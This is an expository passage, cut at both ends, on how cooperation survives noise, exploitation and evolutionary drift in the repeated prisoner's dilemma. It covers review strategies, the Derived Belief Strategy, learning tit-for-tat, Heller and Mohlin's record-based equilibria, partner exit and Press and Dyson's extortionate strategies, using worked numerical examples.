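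However, because Ben is indifferent, he has no reason to forgive exactly 59% of bad parcels rather than 50% or none, and Ann loses if he changes the rate. Heller shows in *Instability of belief-free equilibria* that essentially none of these equilibria is evolutionarily stable.

### Hiding defections among accidents

Ann can collect evidence over several parcels before she decides how to respond, which is known as a review strategy. *Characterizing Belief-Free Review-Strategy Equilibrium Payoffs under Conditional Independence* combines this approach with belief-free equilibrium. A review strategy can sustain cooperation, but any test that tolerates accidents also lets a partner pass off some deliberate defections as accidents.

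Suppose Ann cooperates for 100 rounds and then counts Ben's visible defections. An honest partner with a 5% error rate produces 5 on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 2.2. If Ann punishes any partner with 10 or more, she wrongly punishes 2.8% of honest partners.

Ben can also add deliberate defections at random times. About one in twenty will fail because his clerk will send good stock by mistake. The table shows how often he escapes punishment.

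| Deliberate defections in 100 rounds | Chance of staying below 10 visible defections |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 3 | 80% |
| 4 | 68% |
| 5 | 53% |
| 6 | 36% |

Ben can therefore make up to five deliberate defections and go unpunished more often than not, but he does best with three. Suppose condemning a partner leads to ten rounds of mutual defection, in which each player loses about 18 points. After allowing for errors, each deliberate defection raises Ben's expected payoff before punishment by about 1.8 points. Three defections gain him about 5.3 points and add about 3.1 to his expected loss from punishment. He ends up only about 2 points better off than if he hadn't deliberately defected, in a match worth nearly 300, while Ann loses about 11.

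A stricter threshold removes almost all of that profit. If Ann punishes at 8 or more, Ben can deliberately defect up to twice and still probably escape punishment, but he gains almost nothing from even one defection. However, Ann also wrongly punishes 13% of honest partners. Over ten such matches, an honest partner would have about a 75% chance of being wrongly punished at least once, compared with 25% at the old threshold. Each honest player loses about 2.3 points a match to false alarms, up from 0.5. On these figures, the stricter threshold is worthwhile for Ann only if at least one partner in six would cheat.

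Ben does much better if he can see the same count as Ann. He can then wait until the last few rounds and defect just often enough to bring the total to 9. On average he can defect about four times, gaining about 2 points each time, with very little added risk of punishment. Public signals help honest players coordinate, but they also show a cheat how close he is to being punished. Ann can limit the damage by hiding the threshold or the length of the review from Ben.

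### Separating an accident from a change of policy

A simple count of defections ignores their order. Au and Nau used that order in a program called the Derived Belief Strategy (DBS), which they entered in a 2005 tournament with a 10% error rate. Unlike in most models, a program received no signal when an error flipped its own move, so contrition was of little use.

DBS predicts its partner's move from the outcome of the last round. It starts by assuming that the partner plays tit-for-tat. If the partner responds to an outcome the same way several times in a row, DBS treats that response as a fixed rule.

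1. When the partner breaks a fixed rule, DBS keeps the rule and starts counting violations.
2. If the partner next obeys the rule, DBS puts the violation down to noise and resets the count to zero.
3. If the count passes a limit, which was 4 in the most successful version, DBS concludes that the partner has changed its policy and begins to learn new rules. It keeps using the old ones until they also fail.
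4. Throughout, DBS picks the move with the best expected total over the next 60 rounds, assuming that its current model of the partner stays correct.

The limit has to be well above one because errors can occur in consecutive rounds. At a 10% error rate, a 200-round game has an 84% chance of at least two errors in a row and a 16% chance of at least three.

The best version of DBS came third out of 165 programs, with an average of 408 points a game. Tit-for-two-tats and tit-for-tat both averaged about 388 and came 30th and 33rd. The two programs ahead of DBS each belonged to a team of twenty in which the other nineteen recognised it by an opening sequence of moves and then let it exploit them. The averages for the two full teams were 380 and 352.

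Against programs outside such teams, DBS and its partner both cooperated in 54% of rounds, compared with 33% for tit-for-tat. Tit-for-two-tats reached 55%, but its partners defected while it cooperated in 20% of rounds, compared with 15% for DBS. Au and Nau also entered a program that estimated how often its partner cooperated but could not detect noise. It finished around 30th in three runs and 70th in the other two, which suggests that noise detection contributed a good deal to DBS's performance.

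DBS doesn't probe its partners with exploratory defections, because Au and Nau thought that these were too risky with partners who were themselves adapting and that games were too short to learn a complicated strategy. Because of the reset in step 2, a partner who defects after mutual cooperation only every second or third time keeps returning the count to zero, so the count alone will never lead DBS to treat those defections as deliberate.

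DBS has had mixed results in later tournaments with noise. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), it had the best median score at a 5% error rate, 2.573 per round, ahead of strategies trained in noise. Glynatsi and colleagues, however, found that DBS ranked highly in ordinary tournaments but not in noisy ones. The 2017 study used a fixed error rate and a fixed set of opponents, while theirs used many different sets, so DBS's success with noise probably depends on its opponents. *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) introduces a successor meant to combine DBS's modelling of the partner with the reliable cooperation of forgiving tit-for-tat.

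### Judging a partner by results

DBS needs to observe its partner's moves, even if errors may have changed them. *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) removes that requirement with an agent that looks only at its own rewards. The agent cooperates when its average reward is above a threshold and plays selfishly when the average is below it.

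The threshold lies between what the agent would earn if both sides cooperated and what it would earn by cooperating with a defector:

threshold = (1 − α) × (reward from mutual cooperation) + α × (reward from cooperating with a defector).

A larger α makes the agent more lenient. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and α = 0.05, the threshold is 2.85. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove two long-run guarantees for games in which average rewards don't depend on the starting position. If the partner cooperates, both earn the full reward from cooperation. If the partner's behaviour leaves the agent's average reward below the threshold in the long run, the partner earns no more than it would from mutual defection.

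A partner who knows the threshold can take advantage of the gap between these guarantees. If Ben cheats in just under 5% of rounds, Ann's average stays above 2.85 and she keeps cooperating, while he averages almost 3.1. By the definition used here, he exploits her forever, although only slightly. Lowering α would reduce his profit but make Ann more likely to mistake bad luck for cheating.

Peysakhovich and Lerer tested the idea with neural networks that learned by trial and error. They trained a cooperative policy by rewarding each agent for the pair's total score, and a selfish policy by rewarding each agent only for its own. To set the threshold for a game of limited length, they simulated matches and allowed for an unlucky run of rewards between two cooperators. In their game Fishery, two agents live on opposite sides of a lake and can't see across. An agent can catch a young fish worth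 1, or leave it to swim to the other side, where it matures and is worth 3. The reward-based agents kept cooperating with cooperators and soon stopped defectors from fully exploiting them.

They then compared their agent with an earlier one, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, in a version of the video game Pong where a player who scores gains 1 point and the partner loses 2. The earlier agent watches each move and estimates how much the partner stands to gain from it. In a risky version of the game, the partner has a 10% chance of losing 20 points instead of always losing 2, so the expected loss is the same.

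| Game | Agent | Points lost by facing a defector, compared with two defectors playing each other | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Pong | Reward-based | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| Standard Pong | Markov tit-for-tat | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| Risky Pong | Reward-based | 12.2 | −5.7 |
| Risky Pong | Markov tit-for-tat | 3.1 | 2.5 |

In the risky game, a partner could gain by defecting against the reward-based agent, because large losses were so rare that the average reward over a 1,000-step match often didn't reveal the cheating. Markov tit-for-tat judged the moves themselves, so it didn't have to wait for the losses, but it can't be used when moves are hidden. Peysakhovich and Lerer concluded that a good agent would have to combine evidence from both moves and rewards.

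### Judging how a partner learns

Both methods can fail when the partner is still learning to play. A beginner may make harmful moves before it learns to cooperate, and a selfish learner may look harmless at first. In *Towards cooperation in learning games*, Clifton and Riché (2020) therefore tried to infer whether a partner's learning algorithm was cooperative. They call their method learning tit-for-tat.

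A learning tit-for-tat agent trains one policy to maximise the two players' total reward and another, used only for punishment, to minimise the partner's reward. It also fits two models to the partner's moves. The first represents a partner that is learning to maximise the total reward while sometimes trying moves at random. The second can fit any pattern of play. If the second model fits the recent moves clearly better, the agent punishes for one episode of 20 rounds.

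A setting called *q* determines how clear the evidence must be before the agent punishes. The agent repeatedly resamples the recent record and checks which model fits better. At *q* = 0.95, it punishes only if the flexible model fits better in at least about 95% of the resamples, while at *q* = 0.55 a bare majority is enough.

Clifton and Riché also built an exploiter that runs the same test on its own behaviour. It acts selfishly whenever it predicts that the test won't detect it, much as Ben would if he knew Ann's count. The table shows average payoffs over 4,000 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection gives each −2. The learning tit-for-tat agent's payoff is listed first. The exploiter assumes that *q* is 0.95.

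| Agent's setting | Against a copy with the same setting | Against the exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0.95 (lenient) | −1.11, −1.11 | −1.41, −0.98 |
| *q* = 0.55 (strict) | −1.28, −1.20 | −0.91, −1.81 |

The lenient agent lost about 0.3 a round to an exploiter that had guessed its setting correctly. The exploiter gained little over honest play, and that gain is uncertain because the standard errors are as high as 0.1. Against the strict agent, the same exploiter misjudged what it could do without being punished and did badly. But two strict agents punished each other needlessly and earned less than two lenient ones, just as honest traders lose when Ann lowers her threshold.

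Clifton and Riché then treated the choice of agent as a game between the two developers. In its equilibrium, one developer picks the lenient setting 88% of the time and the strict one 12%, while the other deploys the exploiter 12% of the time. A small chance of facing the strict setting is enough to make exploitation no better than honest play. The losses were also temporary, since by the end of the matches learning tit-for-tat agents had reached mutual cooperation in every pairing, whether with each other or with an exploiter.

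These agents had two advantages that Ann lacks when parcels spoil on the road. Each agent saw all of its partner's moves and rewards, so only the partner's policy and learning algorithm were hidden. Each could also announce that it was punishing, and its partner would then not retaliate or count the punishment as a defection.

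## Whether cooperation is stable in a population

A population can exploit a cooperator even if none of its members infers anything. Suppose many traders swap parcels in pairs, each pair for many weeks, and traders occasionally copy a strategy that has been earning more than their own. A strategy that profits from the current mix of strategies will spread, whether or not its users know why it works. A cooperative strategy in such a market has to withstand every new strategy that might appear by chance.

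Adami and Hintze (2013), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, give the usual test. Write E(I, J) for what strategy I earns against strategy J. I is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative J, either

E(I, I) > E(J, I), or E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

The first comparison matters most because a rare newcomer almost always plays against users of I. If the two strategies tie on it, the second compares their results in the few matches where one or both players are newcomers.

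If both comparisons are ties, the newcomer's share of the population rises and falls by luck alone, which biologists call neutral drift. In a population of N, a single neutral newcomer has a 1/N chance of eventually taking over.

### From tit-for-tat to always cooperate

Always cooperate is neutral in this sense among tit-for-tat players. At *w* = 0.9, every pairing of the two strategies earns each side 30. Tit-for-tat is therefore not evolutionarily stable, although at this stage nobody loses anything and every recorded parcel is good.

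The trouble starts when someone defects. Let *x* be the share of traders who always cooperate, with the rest playing tit-for-tat. A lone permanent defector earns 50 from each always-cooperator and 14 from each tit-for-tat player, while everyone else earns 30. Defecting pays if

50*x* + 14(1 − *x*) > 30,

which means when *x* is above 4/9, or about 44%. In a market of 100 traders, a single always-cooperator has about a 1 in 45 chance of drifting to that share. That is small for any one newcomer, but newcomers keep arriving.

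The outcome depends on how far the drift has gone. Tit-for-tat earns 9 against a permanent defector and always cooperate earns 0, so defectors reduce the share of always-cooperators, whom they exploit, faster than the share of tit-for-tat players. The table shows what happens when a few defectors enter the population under the replicator model, in which a strategy's share grows at a rate proportional to how far its payoff exceeds the average.

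| Always-cooperators when defectors appear | Highest share defectors reach | Always-cooperators afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | They die out at once | About 40% |
| 60% | 21% | 26% |
| 80% | 79% | Under 1% |
| 90% | 100% | None |

Between 44% and 89%, the outbreak dies out and leaves more tit-for-tat players in the market than before, after which drift can begin again. Above 8/9, or about 89%, too few retaliators remain and cooperation collapses. Tit-for-tat can then recover only if its players make up more than 1/17 of the market, because players in a smaller group meet each other too rarely to offset their losses to defectors.

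### Why no pure strategy is stable, and what mistakes change

Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum showed in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* (1987) that tit-for-tat shares its evolutionary instability with every other strategy that never randomises. Their result applies when players make no mistakes and care enough about the future, and when more than one kind of newcomer can be present at once.

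Two players with the same pure strategy always produce the same sequence of moves. A newcomer can play that same sequence and differ only in how it would respond to a move they never make, so it earns exactly as much as they do. It can earn more only if a third strategy, however rare, makes that move and triggers the different response.

Among tit-for-tat players, the newcomer might be tit-for-two-tats and the third strategy "suspicious tit-for-tat", which defects first and then copies. Tit-for-tat and the suspicious player take turns defecting, and tit-for-tat earns 23.7. Tit-for-two-tats ignores the first defection and earns 27. If a few suspicious players keep arriving, tit-for-two-tats will become more common and tit-for-tat less common, and a trader who cheats a tit-for-two-tats player every other week can then earn 40.5.

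The result also applies to always defect. In a population of defectors, suspicious tit-for-tat earns the same as always defect, so it can spread by drift. It cooperates with anyone who cooperates first, so drift can lead a population into cooperation as well as out of it.

Mistakes remove the ties between strategies, because they make every response matter eventually. With a 1% error rate and no discounting, two tit-for-tat players average 2.25 points a round, but an always-cooperator playing against tit-for-tat averages 2.96. Always cooperating can therefore spread among plain tit-for-tat players without relying on luck.

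Contrite tit-for-tat, which accepts punishment for its own mistakes, does better. It averages 2.98 against itself, while an always-cooperator averages 2.96 against it because the always-cooperator never takes the one unpunished defection that a partner's mistake allows. Boyd (1989), in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, proved that a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable if mistakes are always possible and the strategy is the best response to itself after every possible history. A modified tit-for-tat meets that condition, but so does always defect, so mistakes can stabilise cooperation without making it the only stable outcome.

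### Newcomers that recognise each other

Extortionate strategies do well against a partner who gives in and badly against each other. An extortioner who demands a surplus over P three times as large as the partner's averages 3.73 against an always-cooperator, who averages 1.91. Two extortioners average 1 each, because neither ever cooperates after mutual defection. Adami and Hintze point out that a partner who accepts an extortioner's terms averages more than 1, so extortion can't be evolutionarily stable at any finite rate.

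They found a similar result for a related coercive strategy that holds its partner to an average of 2 whatever the partner does. It earns 2.45 against win-stay, lose-shift, so it wins every match. But two win-stay, lose-shift players earn 3 each when they meet, while two coercive players earn only 2. In the replicator model and in simulations with 1,024 agents, win-stay, lose-shift drove the coercive strategy to extinction.

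The coercive players do much better if they carry a tag, cooperate with anyone who shares it and coerce everyone else. Against permanent defectors, the average payoffs to the row player are:

| | Tagged player | Permanent defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Tagged player** | 3 | 0.75 |
| **Permanent defector** | 2 | 1 |

Both strategies are now evolutionarily stable, and the tagged players win if they start with more than 20% of the population. If their rivals also learn to recognise and cooperate with each other, that threshold rises to 69%. The tagged players therefore keep their advantage only while their rivals lack the same ability, and Adami and Hintze expect others to counter it by copying the tag.

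Players without tags can try to recognise each other by their moves, which requires remembering more than one round. In 2004, a University of Southampton team entered a tournament with sixty programs that opened with a prearranged sequence of five to ten moves. When two of them recognised each other, one cooperated for the rest of the match while the other defected. The team's programs took the first three places. The two leading teams in the 2005 tournament that Au and Nau entered also used opening sequences, even though that tournament had a 10% error rate.

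Noise makes it hard to choose the sequence's length. At that error rate, a five-move sequence arrives intact 59% of the time and a ten-move sequence only 35%. But a program that moves at random would produce the five-move sequence once in 32 matches and the ten-move sequence only once in 1,024. In *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*, the Southampton team (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007) treated this as the problem of sending a message down a noisy line and used error-correcting codes, which remain readable after a few wrong moves.

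These teams aimed for the highest single score, which is a poor guide to survival in a population. Both leading teams in 2005 averaged less per member than tit-for-tat. If players copied successful strategies, the programs that gave up their points would disappear, and the top scorers would have none left to exploit.

### Generous strategies

Stewart and Plotkin agree that extortion fails in all but the smallest populations, but they found that another branch of the same mathematical family thrives. A generous strategy of this kind guarantees that whenever its user falls short of R, the partner falls short by a fixed fraction χ of that amount:

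R − (partner's average) = χ × (R − own average).

At χ = 1, both players lose equally, as with tit-for-tat. At χ = 0, the partner loses nothing by defecting. This strategy is generous tit-for-tat at its most forgiving safe setting.

Their standard is weaker than evolutionary stability. They call a resident strategy Y "robust" if no newcomer X has more than the 1/N chance of replacing it that luck alone would give. In a large population where payoffs only slightly affect who copies whom, this requires

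E(X, X) + 2E(X, Y) ≤ E(Y, X) + 2E(Y, Y).

Two generous players earn R from each other, so E(Y, Y) = R. The most dangerous newcomers also earn R from each other, since no pair can average more. Putting R in both places and rearranging gives

R − E(X, Y) ≥ ½(R − E(Y, X)).

The newcomer has to lose at least half as much as the resident whenever they fail to cooperate, so χ must be at least one half. The exact bound is (N + 1)/(2N − 1), or about 0.51 in a population of 100.

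This calculation already allows for newcomers that cooperate fully with each other and try to exploit everyone else, so neither a secret handshake nor a long memory will help them against a robust generous strategy. But a strategy that is too generous, letting its partner defect without penalty, falls well short of the standard for robustness. Tit-for-tat also fails to meet it, because at χ = 1 the rule only equalises the two players' payoffs and doesn't raise them back to R.

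Stewart and Plotkin then let populations evolve across all memory-one strategies. All but very small populations spent over 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as chance would predict. These strategies occupy a tiny part of the strategy space, so populations weren't necessarily generous most of the time. Win-stay, lose-shift also did well, although Stewart and Plotkin identified a strategy that could selectively replace it.

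Drift can still replace robust strategies. In a generous population of size N, an always-cooperator earns R from everyone and can take over with probability 1/N. Stewart and Plotkin's result rules out takeover by newcomers that selection favours, but the population can still drift slowly to always cooperate without selection, and selection then favours defectors when they arrive.

### Strangers who see part of a record

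Many traders never meet the same partner twice. If Ann won't see Ben again, she can't punish him, but she can ask a couple of his former partners what he sent them. Heller and Mohlin (2018), in *Observations on Cooperation*, study when this information is enough to keep cooperation stable.

In Heller and Mohlin's model, patient players in a very large population are randomly paired for one round at a time. Before each round, a player sees *k* moves drawn at random from the partner's past rounds with others. In the main version, she responds only to the number of defections among them, not to their order, the date or her own history. Most players choose the strategy with the highest long-run payoff, but a small share ε are commitment types. At least one of these types sometimes cooperates and sometimes defects, whatever it sees. Heller and Mohlin look for equilibria that survive as ε shrinks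 towards zero.

Those few committed players are enough to undermine two earlier explanations of cooperation among strangers. In a "contagious" equilibrium, which Michihiro Kandori and Glenn Ellison developed in the 1990s, everyone cooperates until a partner defects on them and then defects on everyone. Players cooperate because they fear that defecting would set off a spread of defection. But if even one player in the population always defects, everyone should assume that defection is already spreading, and nobody has a reason to keep cooperating.

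The other explanation relies on belief-free equilibria, which keep each player indifferent between cooperating and defecting whatever the partner's record. With commitment types in the population, a partner with a bad record is more likely to defect now. The gain from defecting usually depends on whether the partner cooperates or defects, so a player can't be indifferent at every record.

### The mixture that sustains cooperation

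Heller and Mohlin show that when cooperation is possible in this setting and players see at least two moves, essentially one pattern supports it. Everyone cooperates if the partner's sample contains no defections and defects if it contains two or more. If it contains exactly one, some players defect and others cooperate, with an average probability *q* of defecting.

The divided response to one defection is necessary. If nobody punished a single defection, Ben could avoid most punishment by defecting so rarely that hardly anyone would see two of his defections in the same sample. If everybody did, each defection would appear in the samples of *k* later partners on average and provoke *k* more. With *k* at 2 or above, defections would multiply until cooperation disappeared.

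One of Heller and Mohlin's examples can be rescaled so that T, R, P and S are 5, 3, 1 and −5, which makes being cheated much worse than in the usual game. Players see two past moves, and the committed players choose each move by tossing a coin.

Suppose *q* is 1/6 and 1% of players are committed. Ordinary players then defect in about 0.5% of their rounds, always in response to something in a record. A player sees exactly one defection in about 1.5% of samples. A third of those samples come from committed players, who defect half the time, so a partner with one recorded defection has a 1/6 chance of defecting now.

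Defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and 6 against a defector. It also leaves a mark that an average of two later partners will see, and each of them then defects with probability *q* = 1/6. Each such defection lowers the player's payoff by R − S = 8, so the expected future loss is 2 × 1/6 × 8 = 2.67, whoever the current partner is.

| Defections in the partner's sample | Chance the partner defects now | Gain from defecting, S = −5 | Gain from defecting, S = 0 |
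|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1/6 | 2.67 | 1.83 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 4 | 1.5 |

With S at −5, the gain is less than the future loss for a clean record, equal to it for one defection and greater for two, so the mixture prescribes each player's best response. Punishing a single defection yields a higher payoff than forgiving it when fewer than a sixth of ordinary players punish, and a lower payoff when more do, so the population tends to return to that proportion.

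The last column shows why this fails with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Defecting now gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, so the immediate gain is largest against the partners with the best records. The prospect of later losses therefore cannot make a player cooperate with these partners while defecting against those with bad records. Heller and Mohlin prove that always defecting is then the only equilibrium of their main model that survives the presence of commitment types, under a mild condition on how those types behave and however many past moves players see. If players can also respond to dates and to their own history, the result is weaker and rules out only full cooperation.

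The mixture is evolutionarily stable when it exists, unlike tit-for-tat in a market without mistakes. The committed players serve the same purpose as mistakes in Boyd's proof. They keep bad records in circulation, so an always-cooperator who drifts in gets a lower payoff by ignoring them.

### Which records help

The content of the records matters as much as their number. Heller and Mohlin compare four kinds of record, and the table gives the conditions, in terms of T, R, P and S, under which each kind sustains cooperation when players see at least two past deals.

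| What a player sees of each past deal | Condition | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 5, 3, 1, −5 | 3, 2, 0, −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's move | T − R < P − S | No | Yes | Borderline |
| Whether anyone defected, but not who | 2(T − R) < R − S | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both players' moves | 2(T − R) < R − S | No | Yes | Yes |
| The partner's move, only if the other side cooperated | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |

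In the borderline case, cooperation can be an equilibrium but isn't evolutionarily stable. If players see only one past move, cooperation also requires T − R to be less than R − P, because some players will forgive the single defection they see, and a permanent defector can exploit them.

The second row reflects a problem with complaints that nobody can verify. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cheating a cooperator gains 2 points and each later retaliation loses the cheat 3, so cheating is worth avoiding only if it provokes at least two-thirds of a retaliation on average. But an unverified complaint marks the victim's record as well as the cheat's, which doubles the retaliation. Each defection would then provoke an average of four-thirds of a new one, and the number of defections would keep growing.

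Showing observers both players' moves doesn't solve this when the temptation is that strong, even though it lets them tell a cheat from a victim. Retaliation has to be so common that a player who defected on a cooperator was more likely to have been punishing a bad record than to be a committed defector. Mutual defection then looks like a worse sign than defecting on a cooperator, so players who defect on likely defectors damage their own records.

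The last row, which hides some of the evidence, can sustain cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma. If Ben defects against a defector, no later partner learns of it, so he can punish without damaging his record. His record shows only how he treated people who cooperated with him, which is what Ann wants to know. Publishing only this information in a market would support honest trade among strangers better than publishing everything.

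### Leaving a partner

If traders can leave their partners, Ben can cheat Ann, leave before she retaliates and start again with someone who doesn't know he cheated. *Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) tests what learning agents do when they have that option.

Twenty agents played in random pairs for episodes of 20 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. After each round, either agent could end the partnership, and both could then be randomly matched with others. New partners knew nothing about each other. The agents used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run payoff of each action in each situation from experience. They could follow one policy in the first round with a partner and another in later rounds.

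Within 100 episodes, most agents had learned to defect on new partners, and for a while they defected later in partnerships too. By about episode 100,000, the main rule in established partnerships was to leave a partner who defected and stay with one who cooperated. Tit-for-tat and always cooperate then displaced permanent defection. Cooperation levelled off at about 75% after five million episodes. When the experimenters instead matched agents at random every round, the agents soon learned to defect throughout.

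The opening defection, which the literature calls hazing, makes each new partnership start with a loss. An agent who cheats an established partner and loses it has to take that loss again with the next one. Some agents also learned to leave any new partner who had cooperated in the first round, since they had just exploited that partner and the next one wouldn't know.

Suppose partners defect together for *h* rounds and then cooperate, and any mismatch sends them back to the beginning. A patient player who cheats in the first cooperative round of every cycle earns 1 in each of the *h* rounds and then 5, which averages (*h* + 5)/(*h* + 1) per round. That is 5 with no opening defections, 3 with one and 2.33 with two. With one, cheating earns the same as cooperating, as it did against win-stay, lose-shift's single round of punishment, so a stable partnership must open with at least two rounds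 of defection.

Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, prove the general version for players who follow fixed sequences of moves. Two opening defections are enough to make cooperation stable if the discount factor is above about 0.62. Longer openings lower that threshold towards 1/2, the threshold for grim trigger. If partnerships also restart by accident, cooperation can be stable only when the chance of an accidental restart in each round is below 1/2.

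In simulations of the replicator model from 100,000 random starting mixes, populations usually settled on sequences with longer hazing periods than cooperation required. A sequence that starts cooperating as early as possible does badly while many others are still defecting. As the available sequences got longer, fewer populations reached the most efficient one.

The learning agents fit this theory only loosely. With two policies, they opened with a single defection and still cooperated most of the time, although that pattern would be unstable if a cheat were simply forced to restart. A real departure may hurt the cheat more than a restart, because it has to find another cooperator among the available agents. When Russell and colleagues allowed a third policy, for the second round with a partner, agents mostly defected in both of the first two rounds and cooperation fell to about 60%. Those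 two rounds make up only a tenth of a 20-round episode, so most of the shortfall must come from partnerships that broke up or never settled into cooperation.

### Choosing partners from limited records

In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, Leung, Turrini and colleagues had every agent pick a partner in each round. The partner couldn't refuse, and the two played once, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Each agent remembered only the last move it knew of for every other agent.

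When agents could learn only from their own dealings, fewer than 20% of games ended in mutual cooperation. The share rose to just over 40% when both the chooser and the chosen agent used the result to learn whom to pick in future. Adding one randomly selected observer to each game raised the share above 90% in a population of 30. With 50 agents, it dropped to about 85%, and a second observer brought it back above 90%.

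Observers helped partly because they made it safer to try new partners. Without observers, agents picked an average of 1.5 different partners per episode, so a cooperator was badly hurt if its regular partner changed policy. With observers, they picked an average of 4.26. Always-cooperators and tit-for-tat players could then find each other, and a defector's next partner was more likely to know what it had done.

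These payoffs are on the borderline in Heller and Mohlin's first condition, yet the agents cooperated based on very limited records. Partner choice probably explains the difference, since an agent with a bad record now loses partners as well as facing retaliation. But the three studies of exit and partner choice share two authors, and the learning experiments used only a few dozen simple agents, so it isn't clear how far the percentages would apply to other learners.

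In the runs with observers, most agents came to play tit-for-tat, and always-cooperators were the next largest group. When Leung and colleagues raised the rate of random choices from the usual 1% to 5%, more agents became always-cooperators, the population resisted defectors less well, and mutual cooperation stayed below 80%.

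## How a fixed strategy can exploit a partner that learns

So far, Ben has tried to learn Ann's strategy and exploit it. But an agent that always finds its best response is predictable, and Ann can use this when she chooses her strategy. In *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* (1989), Gilboa and Samet point out that this predictability can be a weakness of the strategy they found for playing against finite automata. A player limited to automata can sometimes "blackmail" an unlimited opponent who uses this strategy, because she knows he will settle on the response that is most profitable for him against her automaton.

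Suppose Ann gives her clerk this four-state machine, starting in state 1.

| State | Ann's move | Next state if Ben cooperates | Next state if Ben defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defect | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | Cooperate | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | Defect | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | Defect | 1 | 3 |

If Ben sends good stock every week, Ann alternates between rubbish and good stock, so he averages 1.5 and she averages 4. If he cheats her whenever she is about to cooperate, he gets 5, then has to cooperate for three weeks and get 0 each time before she cooperates again, so he averages 1.25. If he never cooperates, he averages 1. A patient Ben who works out Ann's machine will therefore send good stock every week, and she exploits him. With a larger machine, Ann could push her average towards 13/3 (about 4.33) while leaving Ben just over the 1 he could get by defecting.

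Ann has this power only because Ben can gain something by going along with her. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, Gilboa and Samet show that the unlimited player can hold any finite automaton to the least it could have secured for itself. But *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1991) proves that if one player's machines have *n* states and the other's have some power of *n*, such as *n*³, the advantage of the larger machines vanishes as *n* grows.

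### How to fix a share of the surplus

Ann doesn't need four states to do this. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that extortionate strategies need to look back only one round. These strategies belong to a wider family called zero-determinant strategies, after the matrix algebra in the original proof.

The bookkeeping behind Akin's test, which balances Ann's switches to defection against her switches back, gives a shorter derivation. For any memory-one strategy, with v_CC again the share of rounds that end in CC, it requires that

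(p_CC − 1)v_CC + (p_CD − 1)v_CD + p_DC v_DC + p_DD v_DD = 0.

This is true whatever Ben does. The left-hand side is a weighted average of four numbers that Ann controls. If she makes those numbers proportional to a quantity that depends on the round's outcome, the long-run average of that quantity must be zero.

If she wants three times Ben's surplus over P, the quantity to choose is her surplus minus three times his.

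| Last round | Ann's surplus | Ben's surplus | Ann's minus 3 × Ben's | Ann cooperates next with probability | With φ = 1/26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4φ | 11/13 |
| CD | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13φ | 1/2 |
| DC | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7φ | 7/26 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scaling factor φ can be any positive number up to 1/13, beyond which the probability after CD would be negative. It affects how quickly Ann responds and can change the players' scores, but not the ratio of their surpluses. For a different demand, χ takes the place of 3, and

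Ann's average − P = χ × (Ben's average − P).

If Ann instead makes the four numbers depend only on Ben's payoff, she can fix his score. Adami and Hintze studied a coercive strategy that does this.

Ann's vector doesn't look especially greedy, since she usually keeps cooperating after mutual cooperation and forgives half of Ben's defections. But she sometimes defects on a cooperating partner, and she never cooperates after mutual defection, so Ben always has to cooperate first to end it.

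### Why giving in pays, and when refusing does

If Ben always cooperates, every round is either CC or DC. Ann defects with probability 4/26 after CC and cooperates with probability 7/26 after DC, so in the long run 7/11 of rounds are CC and 4/11 are DC. Ben averages 3 × 7/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91. Ann averages (3 × 7 + 5 × 4)/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73. Her surplus is 30/11 and his is 10/11.

No strategy gives Ben a higher score than always cooperating, no matter how many past rounds he remembers. His surplus is always a third of hers, so he can raise his own score only by raising hers three times as fast. The two scores can rise together only until they reach the limit of what the game allows, where every round ends in CC or DC. Ben reaches that limit by always cooperating. The table shows his scores with some other strategies.

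| Ben's strategy | Ben's average | Ann's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1.91 | 3.73 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, *g* = 1/3 | 1.54 | 2.62 |
| Toss a coin | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1.45 | 2.36 |
| Tit-for-tat or always defect | 1 | 1 |

A naive learner, which improves its own payoff while treating Ann's strategy as fixed, will tend to move up this table. Press and Dyson call such a partner an "evolutionary" player. Giving in by always cooperating is still Ben's best response at *w* = 0.9. If Ann opens with a defection, he gets a total of about 15.1 by giving in and 10 by always defecting. She gets about 39.9 if he gives in, nearly 10 more than from honest trading.

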